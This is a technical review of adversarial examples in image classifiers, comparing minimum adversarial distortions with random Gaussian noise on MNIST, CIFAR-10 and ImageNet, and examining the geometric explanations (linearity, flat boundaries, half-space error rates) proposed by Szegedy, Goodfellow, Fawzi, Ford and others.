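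*Persistent Classification* (Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues, 2024), which repeated the 2013 measurements, supports the trend but not the exact sizes. It used L-BFGS on 300 digits per classifier. Linear classifiers with weight decay λ = 0.0001, 0.01 and 1 had average distortions of 0.123, 0.178 and 0.278, while test accuracy fell from 92.09% to 86.89%. The average distortion at the heaviest decay was about 2.3 times that at the lightest, as in 2013. Networks with two layers of 100 or 200 units had averages of 0.086 and 0.087. All five averages are larger than the originals, the linear ones by nearly a factor of two. The networks used ReLU units instead of sigmoids, and the weight penalty had a different formula, which may explain some of the difference. The searches may also contribute, because they give only upper bounds on the smallest distortion.

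### Gaussian noise from 0.06 to 1

To compare the distortions with Gaussian noise of equal size, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training digits in half and trained three more sigmoid networks. They used the first half to train network A, which had two layers of 100 units, and network B, which had layers of 123 and 456 units. They used the second half to train network C, which had the same layers as A.

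Random Gaussian noise of size 0.06 added at most half a percentage point to the classifiers' error rates, which were about 2% on test digits. Distortions of about the same size, computed to fool the classifiers, raised the error rates to 100%.

Larger noise caused only a few more errors. The two sigmoid networks in the first table made no errors on training images, either without noise or with noise of size 0.1. With noise of size 0.3, about five times their average minimum distortion, the network with layers of 100 units misclassified 5% of the images and the one with layers of 200 misclassified 4.3%. The autoencoder-based classifier misclassified 0.8% at 0.1 and 3.1% at 0.3.

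Among the linear classifiers, noise of size 0.3 most affected the one with the weakest weight decay, raising its error rate from 6.7% on clean training digits to 15.6%. The error rates of the other two rose much less, from 10% to 11.3% with λ = 0.01 and from 21.2% to 22.7% with λ = 1. Fooling these two also took larger computed changes, although they made more errors on clean digits.

The unidentified classifier in the 2013 comparison still labelled 51% of the digits correctly under Gaussian noise of size 1, meaning noise with a standard deviation equal to the whole range from black to white.

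Goodfellow and colleagues tested a maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, on noise of the same size with no digit underneath. The network assigned a digit with more than 50% confidence to 98.35% of 10,000 noise samples. Of these confident answers, 45.3% were 5s and none were 8s. Answers this lopsided would be right only about one time in ten by chance, so an accuracy of 51% on noisy digits means that the digits still influenced many of the answers.

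The 2013 paper gives no error rates for noise sizes between 0.3 and 1. Bell and colleagues help fill this gap by measuring persistence, the largest noise size up to which at least 70% of an image's noisy copies keep its label. It averaged 0.65 for their network with two layers of 100 units and 0.73 for the one with two layers of 200. If their networks behave like the originals, the error rate rises from almost zero at 0.1 to about 5% at 0.3, 30% near 0.7 and 50% at 1.

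These averages also give a ratio of noise to adversarial distortion that doesn't depend on the unidentified classifier. For the two networks, noise that changed 30% of the labels was 7.6 and 8.4 times as large as the average adversarial distortion. For the three linear classifiers, the ratio was between 6.9 and 7.7, even though the distortions differed by more than a factor of two. Classifiers that needed a larger adversarial distortion also withstood larger noise, in nearly the same proportion.

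### Perturbations tested on other networks

A successful search guarantees an error rate of 100%, so that figure isn't directly comparable with the error rates under noise. In another test without this problem, Szegedy and colleagues took digits they had perturbed to fool one classifier and gave them to the others, with no further search. Like noise, such a perturbation is fixed before the second classifier is tested, so any extra errors must come from the pattern of the change.

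The first version of the test used training digits and the six original classifiers. Each row below is one kind of change, and the columns give the classifiers' error rates on the changed digits.

| Change (size) | Linear, λ = 0.0001 | Linear, λ = 0.01 | Linear, λ = 1 | Two layers of 100 | Two layers of 200 | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For linear, λ = 0.0001 (0.062) | 100% | 11.7% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
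| For linear, λ = 0.01 (0.1) | 87.1% | 100% | 35.2% | 35.9% | 27.3% | 9.8% |
| For linear, λ = 1 (0.14) | 71.9% | 76.2% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
| For two layers of 100 (0.058) | 28.9% | 13.7% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| For two layers of 200 (0.065) | 38.2% | 14% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| For autoencoder (0.086) | 23.4% | 16% | 24.8% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise (0.1) | 5.0% | 10.1% | 18.3% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
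| Gaussian noise (0.3) | 15.6% | 11.3% | 22.7% | 5% | 4.3% | 3.1% |

In the second row, perturbations of size 0.1 computed for a linear classifier gave the two sigmoid networks error rates of 35.9% and 27.3%, while noise of the same size gave them 0%. Since the sizes are equal and neither sigmoid network was used to compute the perturbations, the difference comes from the perturbations' direction.

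Perturbations made for the linear classifier with the weakest weight decay hardly affected the sigmoid networks, which had error rates of 2% and 3.9% on the perturbed images. One reason is that these perturbations were smaller, with an average distortion of 0.062. Tanay and Griffin's analysis suggests another reason, which is that weak decay lets the boundary tilt to fit a few unusual training digits, and a different classifier need not share that tilt. With strong decay, the perturbations point more closely from one class's mean image towards another's, a direction that most accurate classifiers have to respond to.

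All six classifiers had been trained on the same digits, however, and might have shared their weaknesses for that reason alone. The second version of the test therefore used networks A, B and C, two of which shared no training digits with the third. It also used test digits, which none of the networks had been trained on. Szegedy and colleagues first gave each network the perturbations computed for the other two. They then enlarged every perturbation to a size of 0.1, keeping its direction, and repeated the test.

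| Change to the test digits | Size | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Computed for A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Computed for B | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Computed for C | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Computed for A, enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
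| Computed for B, enlarged | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Computed for C, enlarged | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |

At their original size, the perturbations gave the other networks error rates of 5.1% to 26.2%, at least twice the rates under noise of size 0.06. When enlarged, they gave error rates of 22% to 98%, while noise of the same size gave 2.6% to 2.8%. Enlarging the noise by the same proportion raised error rates by no more than 0.4 percentage points.

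Geometry can explain why a modest enlargement had such a large effect. Suppose that network B's boundary is flat near a digit and lies at a distance d. A perturbation at an angle φ to the shortest route must have size d / cos φ to reach the boundary. If d is 0.06, a perturbation of size 0.06 reaches the boundary only if it points exactly along the shortest route, while one of size 0.1 reaches it whenever cos φ is at least 0.6, so φ can be as large as 53°. A perturbation computed for one network could therefore be some way off the best direction for another and still fool it.

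The perturbation directions were more alike when networks shared training data. Networks A and B were trained on the same half of the data, and enlarged perturbations made for one caused error rates of 96% and 98% on the other. Between networks trained on different halves, the rates were 22% to 50%. Different layer sizes seem to have mattered less than different data, although three networks are too few to separate the two effects properly.

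Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, close to those of a linear classifier, and so respond to similar changes in the image. They perturbed digits to fool a maxout network, then gave the same digits to a linear softmax classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. An RBF network, whose units respond only to images near a stored pattern, agreed with the maxout network in 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues accepted that their hypothesis doesn't explain every shared mistake.

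They also combined twelve maxout networks that differed only in their starting weights and other random choices during training. Changes of 0.25 per pixel, computed for just one of the twelve, raised the combined classifier's error rate to 87.9%. Changes computed for all twelve raised it to 91.1%, so almost all of the damage came from directions the networks shared.

Transfer would also be easier if many short perturbations, rather than just one, could push each image across the decision boundary. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) looked for such perturbations in networks trained on CIFAR-10's small colour images. For each of 100 test images, they found a short perturbation that changed the label, then another at right angles to it, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly with each new direction.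 In a normally trained network, the perturbations became noticeable to the eye only after the fiftieth direction. Most combinations of these directions also led to a nearby boundary, so a second network could differ a lot from the first and still be fooled by small perturbations in some of the same directions.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied networks that represent more features than they have internal dimensions, so the features overlap and a change aimed at one also affects others. In artificial tasks where they could control the overlap, the share of perturbations that fooled a second model rose from 5% to 98% as they made the two models' arrangements of features more alike. They describe overlap as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial perturbations, so it may or may not be the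 cause in the 2013 networks.

### AlexNet and the missing convolutional results

None of the classifiers in the 2013 MNIST experiments was convolutional, although convolutional networks were already the leading method for recognising photographs. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that they had no MNIST results for such networks yet. They expected similar behaviour because of their first experiments with one such network, AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition for classifying photographs.

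"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports an average distortion of 0.006508 for AlexNet over 64 randomly chosen examples. This is less than two of the 255 brightness steps, and about a tenth of the distortion for the sigmoid networks on MNIST. Much of the difference comes from dividing by the number of pixels. AlexNet takes in about 150,000 pixel values, so its distortion has an L2 length of about 2.5, which is longer than the 1.62 and 1.82 for the sigmoid networks. No noise measurement accompanies the AlexNet figure, so it can't be compared with random noise.

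In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) measured average adversarial distortion for several networks, including a convolutional one. They also tried to undo the perturbations by blurring the images or adding noise. For the convolutional network, a strong blur restored the right label for more than half of the adversarial examples, but test error rose by 3%. Neither method reduced the error on adversarial examples to the level on clean ones.

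Bell and colleagues later made the missing MNIST measurement on nine networks with four convolutional layers each, varying the number of channels, or separate sets of filters, from 2 to 512. The average adversarial distortions were between 0.09 and 0.12, slightly above those of their networks with two ordinary layers. In the five networks with 32 or more channels, the noise that changed 30% of the labels was seven to eight times as large as the adversarial distortion, about the same ratio as in the simpler networks. With 4 to 16 channels, it was about three to five times as large. The 2-channel network was an outlier, with an average persistence of 3.33, or 37 times its adversarial distortion.

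## Why random noise of the same size rarely crosses the boundary

A linear classifier with two labels, which has a flat boundary, shows why direction matters so much more than size. Adding a change r to the image x adds w·r to the score w·x + b, so the effect of r depends on how closely it lines up with the weights w.

### A change along the weights and a random one

Suppose the change points exactly along w and has an RMS size of a. Its L2 length is a√n, so it moves the score by

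a√n‖w‖

Gaussian noise of size σ adds σgᵢ to pixel i, where the gᵢ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It moves the score by

σ(w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ)

A sum of independent normal draws is itself normal, and the variances add up. The sum in brackets therefore has a variance of w₁² + … + wₙ² = ‖w‖², and the noise moves the score by

σ‖w‖Z

where Z is a single standard normal draw. If a and σ are equal, the aligned change moves the score √n times as far as a typical noise sample does. On MNIST, √n is 28. Half of all noise samples push the score the wrong way, and about two thirds have a Z between −1 and 1. To match the aligned change, Z would have to reach 28, which has a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁷².

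A noise sample has a length of about 28σ, but only about σ of that lies along w. The rest runs parallel to the boundary and leaves the score unchanged. A typical sample makes an angle of about 88° with the shortest route to the boundary.

Goodfellow and colleagues made a similar argument for the case where no pixel may change by more than ε. The most effective change then adds ε to each pixel with a positive weight and subtracts ε from each pixel with a negative weight. If the average absolute weight is v and the image has n pixels, this moves the score by εvn. The effect therefore grows in proportion to the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same.

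For example, if a linear model has 784 weights of +0.1 or −0.1 and ε is 0.06, each pixel can change the score by 0.006. These changes add up to 4.7 if they all have the same sign, but if their signs are random, they mostly cancel and typically leave about √784 × 0.006 = 0.17. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the effect to "accidental steganography", because a linear model responds to a faint signal that matches its weights even when the image contains much stronger ones.

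"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" proposed that neural networks are vulnerable because they are close to linear. Maxout and ReLU units consist of linear pieces, and engineers tune sigmoid networks to stay mostly in the nearly straight part of the S-curve. If a network is close to linear, one straight step should fool it without any search. The paper's fast gradient sign method takes such a step, moving every pixel up or down by ε according to the sign of the loss's gradient. With ε = 0.25, the error rate on MNIST test digits was 99.9% for a softmax classifier and 89.4% for a maxout network. These changes have an RMS size of up to 0.25, about four times the average minimum distortions found for the 2013 sigmoid networks, so the test shows that a straight step works but not that it is the shortest one.

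By the same argument, training on noisy images should do little against adversarial perturbations, because the noise averages zero along every direction. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on digits with a random +0.25 or −0.25 added to each pixel. It still misclassified 86.2% of the digits perturbed by the fast gradient sign method. Training on adversarial perturbations instead lowered the error rate to 17.9%. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) also found that adding even large noise during training on CIFAR-10 hardly reduced the networks' susceptibility to attack, and it made them much less accurate.

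### The error rate for one flat boundary

The half-space model lets us calculate the probability that noise changes a label. It assumes that a correctly labelled image lies at an L2 distance D from a flat boundary and that the classifier is wrong everywhere on the far side. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) supports this model with two-dimensional slices through image space, in which the region of errors near an image looks much like a half-space.

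Noise moves the image towards the boundary by σZ, so the label changes when σZ is greater than D. The error rate is

P(Z > D/σ) = Φ(−D/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw is less than z.

The number of pixels doesn't appear in this formula because Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction. Its movement towards the boundary has a standard deviation of σ whether the image has two pixels or 784. Adding pixels makes the noise longer, but only in directions parallel to the boundary.

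The error rate depends on the number of pixels, n, when the distance to the boundary, D, is expressed per pixel. If the minimum RMS distortion is a, then D = a√n, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per pixel gives an error rate of Φ(−a√n/σ). The table gives the noise size needed for a given error rate.

| Error rate under noise | σ as a multiple of D | σ as a multiple of the minimum RMS distortion, for MNIST |
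|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.43 | 12 |
| 5% | 0.61 | 17 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 22 |
| 30% | 1.9 | 53 |
| 50% | no finite size | no finite size |

Under this model, the error rate never quite reaches 50%, because half of all noise samples move the image away from the boundary.

Sutton and colleagues proved a related bound in which n does appear. They drew noise evenly from a ball of radius R around the image and showed that it crosses a flat boundary with a probability of at most

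½(1 − D²/R²)^(n/2)

If the noise length R stays fixed while the number of dimensions n grows, the same length is spread over more directions, so less of it points towards the boundary and the probability of crossing falls exponentially. If R grows as σ√n, as the length of Gaussian noise does, the bound approaches ½exp(−D²/2σ²), where D is the distance to the boundary, which again does not depend on n. Sutton and colleagues constructed a case in which the typical distance to the boundary shrinks towards zero as the dimension rises, and random noise keeps causing errors however many dimensions there are. High dimension therefore protects against noise only if the images stay some distance from the boundary.

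Fawzi and colleagues tested the relationship in 2015 on a linear classifier that separated 4s from 5s. They first scaled each MNIST image to an L2 length of 1. The average distance to the boundary was 0.08, and random changes needed an average length of 0.97 to alter the label 1% of the time. The ratio is about 12, as in the first row of the table. Their theorem for linear classifiers gives only a range for the ratio, from 8.6 to 30 for 784 pixels. Two classifiers with curved boundaries, defined by polynomials of degree 2 and 3, had ratios of 11.3 and 10.5.

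### Why the minimum distortion is small in the first place

The √n argument compares two changes to the same image, and it holds even if the boundary is far away. Goodfellow and colleagues made the stronger claim that a linear model can have adversarial examples simply because its input has enough dimensions.

Tanay and Griffin disputed this in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016). They pointed out that the score w·x is also a sum over all the pixels. If the typical weights and pixel values stay the same, the score grows in proportion to n, as does the effect of an aligned change. Adding pixels therefore doesn't change the ratio of that effect to the score.

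One experiment enlarged MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, adding a little random noise for variety. Linear classifiers had a test error of 2.7% at both sizes. Fooling them on 99% of the digits required changes with an L2 length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, which are nearly the same per pixel, at 0.16 and 0.155. But according to the formula Φ(−D/σ), Gaussian noise would have to be nearly seven times as large on the enlarged digits to cause the same error rate.

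Tanay and Griffin also built a problem that a linear classifier solves without having adversarial examples in the usual sense. Each image was 100 by 100 pixels, with random values in the left half. The right half was black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier gave no weight to the left half and equal weight to every pixel in the right half, so reaching the boundary meant turning the right half mid-grey. That takes an RMS distortion of about 0.35, which is easily visible. A random change of the same size would move the score only about a hundredth as far, because the image has 10,000 pixels and √10,000 = 100.

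Neural networks trained on photographs seem to behave differently from linear classifiers trained on enlarged digits. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank images of seeds, food and AI-generated scenes to four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, and trained 192 networks, each on a single size. The mean squared change that was enough to fool a network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly generally fell as the resolution rose. For one convolutional network that compressed its inputs as JPEG files, the figures correspond to RMS distortions of 0.0054 at the smallest size and 0.0026 at the largest. But the L2 length rose from about 0.6 to 1.8, because the largest images have 39 times as many pixel values.

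Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not settle the cause. Several proofs that high dimension makes adversarial examples inevitable assume that each class of images is spread fairly evenly through the space. The group found instead that each class occupied a tiny share of the space, which shrank as the resolution rose. With these measurements, one well-known lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example falls below zero, which makes it uninformative.

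There is also evidence against the idea that networks are close to linear. A ReLU network divides the space of images into many regions and is exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced straight lines from images to the examples that the fast gradient sign method produced. These lines crossed many regions, usually more than lines in random directions did, which contradicts the assumption that an image and its adversarial example share a linear region. This is less of a problem for the √n argument, which only requires the boundary to be nearly flat over the distances that noise covers. The scores can change slope many times along a line without the boundary curving much.

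### Random directions and random subspaces

Fawzi and colleagues extended the comparison to neural networks in 2016, using the distance to the boundary along a random line through the image. If the line makes an angle θ with the shortest route to a flat boundary, that distance is D/|cos θ|. For a random line in many dimensions, cos θ is close to Z/√n, so the distance is about

√n · D/|Z|

The median of |Z| is 0.67, so the median distance for MNIST is about 42D. Their theorem gives a distance of √d times the minimum distortion, up to constant factors, where d is the number of pixel values.

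They also studied what they call semi-random noise, a mixture of random and adversarial perturbation. One draws m random patterns and then searches for the shortest combination of them that changes the label. The patterns span an m-dimensional subspace, which contains about m/d of the squared length of w. The part of w inside the subspace therefore has a length of √(m/d)‖w‖, and the distance to a flat boundary within the subspace is about

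√(d/m) · D

This is the ordinary minimum distortion when m = d and the random case when m = 1. Because of the square root, an attacker restricted to 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times as long as the minimum.

The prediction was accurate for LeNet, a small convolutional network, on 1,000 MNIST images.

| Subspace dimension, m/d | Predicted distance | Average measured distance, relative to prediction |
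|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2D | 1.00 |
| 1/16 | 4D | 1.01 |
| 1/36 | 6D | 1.03 |
| 1/64 | 8D | 1.01 |
| 1/100 | 10D | 1.05 |

Individual results varied more as the subspace shrank, with a standard deviation of 0.06 in the first row and 0.34 in the last. For three other networks, on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, the averages at m/d = 1/100 were between 1.04 and 1.10. Fawzi and colleagues also built a perturbation from faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". It changed the label the classifier gave a photograph without visibly altering the photograph.

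The smallest subspace in these MNIST tests had about eight dimensions, so the table doesn't cover the case of a single random direction. The theorem is also much looser in that case. For two classes and a flat boundary, it gives a 90% chance that the distance along a random line is between about 9 and 920 times D on MNIST. The exact range from the formula above is 14 to 450 times. Part of this width is unavoidable because some random lines run almost parallel to the boundary and meet it very far away. These lines make the average distance infinite for a perfectly flat boundary.

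For curved boundaries, the theorem needs a condition on the curvature. At each point of the boundary between two classes, Fawzi and colleagues take the largest ball that touches the boundary there and lies wholly on one side, using whichever side allows only the smaller ball. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary, so it is 0 for a flat one. The condition is

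κD ≤ (0.2/ζ₂) · (m/d)

where ζ₂ depends on m and on how certain the result has to be. When the condition holds for every class whose boundary is close enough to matter, the distance within the subspace is between 0.875√ζ₁ and 1.45√ζ₂ times √(d/m) · D, where ζ₁ is a second constant of the same kind. Both constants are close to 1 for large m.

At m = 1, the condition is very strict. With the setting Fawzi and colleagues use to plot the constants, ζ₂ is about 1,090. For an MNIST image at a distance of 1.68, the smallest radius would have to be about 7 million, while the cube of possible images is only 28 across. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the prediction can be accurate even where the condition fails. In two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of three networks, Fawzi and colleagues saw very little curvature except at junctions, where the boundaries of different classes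 meet, though slices can miss curvature in other directions. The theorem allows for junctions because it considers one pair of classes at a time.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, proved a version for Gaussian noise. For a linear classifier with two labels and any error rate ε below one third, the length of noise that causes that error rate is between

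√d · D / √(2 ln(1/ε)) and √d · D / √(1 − √(3ε))

For ε = 1% and 784 pixels, these limits are 9.2D and 31D. The half-space formula gives 12D.

The theorem also covers noise that is stronger in some directions than in others. The factor √d then becomes ‖w‖/‖√Σ w‖, where the matrix Σ contains the variances and covariances of the noise, scaled so that the variances add up to 1. If all the noise lies along w, the factor is 1, and the noise is about as damaging as an adversarial perturbation of the same length. Ordinary Gaussian noise is much less damaging because it is spread evenly over all directions, most of which don't affect the score.

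For neural networks, Franceschi and colleagues replace the curvature condition with a requirement that the boundary near the image lie between two parallel planes, at distances of (1 − γ)D and (1 + γ)D. The boundary can be jagged between them, as it often is in ReLU networks. The limits on the noise then widen mainly by the factors 1 − γ and 1 + γ. This condition is still strict. For a 1% error rate on an MNIST image at a distance of 1.68, the guarantee holds only if the boundary stays between the planes out to a distance of at least 56, twice the diagonal of the cube.

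A test of the Gaussian result used VGG-19, a deep convolutional network, and 30,000 ImageNet photographs. The test added noise only to nearly white pixels and increased it until 15% of samples changed the label. The theory predicted a noise length between ½√d and 2√d times the minimum distortion. Most averages were roughly within that range, though some were higher for images with many white pixels.

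### The formula and the 2013 figures

If D is the average L2 length of the adversarial perturbations, Φ(−D/σ) gives an error rate far below the measured one for the two sigmoid networks of Szegedy and colleagues.

| Classifier | D | σ | Predicted errors | Observed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 1.62 | 0.3 | 0.000003% | 5% |
| Two layers of 200 units | 1.82 | 0.3 | 0.00000007% | 4.3% |
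| Unidentified classifier | 1.6 to 1.8, if similar | 1 | 3% to 5% | 49% |

Direction still matters a lot in these figures, but noise did much more harm than it would if there were a single flat boundary at the average distance. Szegedy and colleagues didn't investigate why, so the explanations below are hypotheses, and more than one may be true.

Images lie at different distances from the boundary, and those closer than average add more errors than the distant ones remove. Croce and Hein's robustness–perturbation curve for a later MNIST network suggests how large this effect is. If the 2013 distances had the same relative spread around an average of 1.68, the predicted error rate would be about 1% at σ = 0.3 and 8% at σ = 1. Accounting for the spread greatly improves the prediction at σ = 0.3, but both figures are still too low.

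Each digit also has nine wrong labels, and noise can cross the boundary to any of them. If all nine boundaries were flat and 1.68 away, the error rate at σ = 1 could be at most 9 × 4.6%, or about 42%. It would be lower than that, because a noise sample that crosses several boundaries still counts as only one error. The number of wrong labels can't explain the result at σ = 0.3 by itself, because the predicted error rate there is so small that multiplying it by nine still leaves it near zero. Combined with the spread of distances, it could in principle account for both results, but only if several wrong labels were almost as close as the nearest one.

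The search may also have overstated the distances, either by aiming at a label that wasn't the nearest or by stopping at a local minimum, but this can't be the whole explanation. If the boundary were a single flat surface, 5% errors at σ = 0.3 would put it at a distance of 0.49, and 49% errors at σ = 1 would put it at 0.025. No single distance fits both results, and the second would mean the search had overstated the distance by a factor of more than 60.

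Curvature of the boundary is another possible explanation. At σ = 1, a noise sample travels about 28 units, nearly all of it sideways, so even a slight bend in the boundary matters. A boundary that curves around the image with a radius of 392 comes one unit closer at that sideways distance. An image 1.68 from the nearest point of the boundary would then effectively be 0.68 from it, and the error rate would rise from 4.6% to about 25%. But curvature can't explain the increase in errors for the linear classifiers, because their boundaries between pairs of classes are exactly flat. Noise of size 0.3 still more than doubled the error rate of the one with the weakest weight decay.

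An experiment by Sutton and colleagues removes two of these explanations. They trained networks to separate pairs of classes in Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 pixel images of clothing, so there were no other rival classes. They also scaled the noise to each image's own adversarial perturbation to remove the effect of different distances. They tested 2,000 random changes per image at each of several sizes. With changes up to five times as long as the adversarial perturbation, at least one of the 2,000 fooled the network on 13% of the vulnerable test images. If the boundary were flat and at the measured distance, this would happen on about 2 in 100,000 images. At up to ten times the length, the share was 57%, compared with the 99% expected for a flat boundary.

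The excess at the smaller size suggests that some of these images had a closer boundary than the attack found, or one that curved towards them. The shortfall at the larger size suggests that other boundaries curved away. The half-space model's predictions can therefore be too low or too high, even with only two classes.

Brightness limits may also have played a part. The 2013 search had to keep pixels within those limits, whereas the D in the formula is the distance without them. If half of the squared weights belong to black pixels that would have to get darker, the shortest permitted route to a flat boundary is √2 times as long. The adversarial distortion then overstates the distance that matters for unclipped noise. If Szegedy and colleagues clipped the noisy pixels, black pixels could only get lighter, so the noise would no longer average zero. The general brightening of the background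 could then add up along the weights, as an adversarial perturbation does.

Bell and colleagues' results for linear classifiers suggest that effects like these are needed to explain the measurements, in addition to rival classes and the spread of distances. Noise that changed 30% of the labels was 6.9 to 7.7 times as large as the average adversarial distortion. With at most nine flat boundaries, none closer than D, a 30% error rate requires σ to be at least D/1.83. On MNIST, that makes the noise at least 15 times as large as the minimum RMS distortion for every image, and so on average. The measured ratio was only about half that, so the measured adversarial distortions must have been at least twice the distance to the nearest flat boundary, unless clipping or some other difference made the noise more harmful than plain Gaussian noise.

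## What errors in noise reveal about the nearest error

Szegedy and colleagues explained differently why noise does so little harm. They described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" in the space of images, which random sampling around an image would rarely hit. They wanted to understand how a network that labels nearly all new images correctly could have an error right next to almost every one of them. They suggested that errors might be extremely rare but "dense (much like the rational numbers)". There is a rational number between any two points on a line, yet a point drawn at random has zero probability of being rational. Similarly, a test image would almost never be an error itself but would always have one close by. They did not know how often such errors occur.

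The comparison with rational numbers can't be literally true of a neural network whose scores change continuously with the pixel values. If a wrong label has the highest score at one point, it also has the highest score throughout a small ball around that point. Errors therefore fill a volume, which the rational numbers do not. By the same argument, a correctly classified image has a small ball around it that contains no errors. A looser version of the idea is still possible, in which many small, separate error regions lie scattered near each image.

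Random noise would miss narrow error regions. If one were a ball centred 1.68 from an MNIST digit, with a radius of half that distance, every point in it would lie within 30° of the direction from the digit to its centre. In 784 dimensions, fewer than 1 in 10²³⁰ random directions come that close to a given one, so no experiment would hit the ball. Yet noise of size 0.3 caused the 2013 sigmoid networks to misclassify 4% to 5% of digits. Those errors must come from much wider regions or from an enormous number of narrow ones.

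The rival view is the half-space model, in which the errors near an image form one broad region behind a nearly flat boundary. The error rate in noise then determines the distance to the nearest error, whereas if the errors lay in pockets, an image could have one very close to it and still never be misclassified in noise.

### From an error rate to a distance

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer, Carlini and Cubuk used this link to predict how close the nearest error should be. If noise of size σ crosses a flat boundary at distance D with probability μ = Φ(−D/σ), then

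D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value that a standard normal draw falls below with probability μ. It is negative when the error rate μ is under 50%, so D is positive.

For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so a linear classifier that makes 1% errors in noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has its nearest error at a distance of 0.23 from the original image. In three dimensions, this would be unremarkable, because a typical noise sample has a length of only 0.17. But a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each), and a typical sample of the same noise has a length of 5.54. The nearest error is therefore about 24 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy image is.

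As the error rate in noise falls, the predicted distance to the nearest error grows only slowly. Reducing the rate from 1% to one in a million roughly doubles the distance, from 2.33σ to 4.75σ. Ford and colleagues point out that even in very strong noise, with σ = 0.6, a classifier would need an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵ to keep the nearest error more than 5 units away. On ImageNet photographs, changes shorter than 5 units were almost imperceptible, even when they chose the changes to reduce a standard measure of visual similarity as far as possible. On this account, an error rate that most people would call small is enough to imply adversarial examples, without any strange property of the decision boundary.

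### Tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Neural networks have curved boundaries, so the formula might fail for them. To test it, Ford and colleagues used three CIFAR-10 networks (with normal training, adversarial training and training on noisy images) and two ImageNet networks (with normal training and training on noisy images). For each test image, they found the noise size that caused errors on 1% of samples, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent. For a linear classifier, the distance to the nearest error would be 2.33 times that noise size.

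Most results were close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, and its errors were farther away than predicted.

The agreement is less precise than it looks in the published plots. Each point is a median over 50 images, which hides how much single images vary. The search covered only distances up to 1, so the plots show any longer distance as 1. The search can also miss the nearest error, so some images that appear to fit the formula may have an error closer than it predicts.

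The predicted distance to the nearest error agrees well with the distance found by search for some images and poorly for others. For one CIFAR-10 image, noise of size 0.05 caused errors on about 1.7% of the noisy copies, which implies an error at a distance of 0.106, and the search found one at 0.12. For another CIFAR-10 image, Ford and colleagues give a prediction of 0.081, but the search found an error at 0.159. The error rate they state for that image, 0.21%, implies a distance of about 0.11, so one of their figures is probably a misprint, but the error they found is farther away than either value.

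The paper's ImageNet example is a photograph of a panda. With noise of size 0.08, the classifier labeled it "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time, which implies a distance of 0.246 to that label's boundary if the boundary is flat. A search for that label found an error at 0.189, but a search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. If the indri boundary were flat, the same noise would produce "indri" on 38% of samples. If the true share was much lower, the indri region must be narrow or its boundary must curve away from the image.

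Ford and colleagues also averaged many noisy copies of one CIFAR-10 image, all of which the network had mislabelled. Each copy was about 2.8 from the original, but the average was only 0.33 away, and the network still mislabelled it. A flat boundary explains this well. The mislabelled copies have all moved towards the boundary, so that part of the noise survives the averaging, while the sideways parts point in random directions and cancel. Under the pockets hypothesis, the copies would have landed in scattered pockets, and there would be no reason for their average to be an error too. The check covers only one image, and the network gave the wrong label a probability of just 55.3%.

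The two-dimensional slices that resemble a half-space are weaker evidence. In another slice, through an image and two errors found by noise, the boundary stayed well away from the image. Even a perfectly flat boundary could look that distant, because the directions from the image to the two errors are almost parallel to the boundary, which makes the slice nearly parallel to it too.

The errors are also spread across many images. Even for a network trained on noise of size 0.1, about 40% of CIFAR-10 test images had an error rate of at least 0.1% in that noise. For each of those images, the formula implies an error within a distance of about 0.31.

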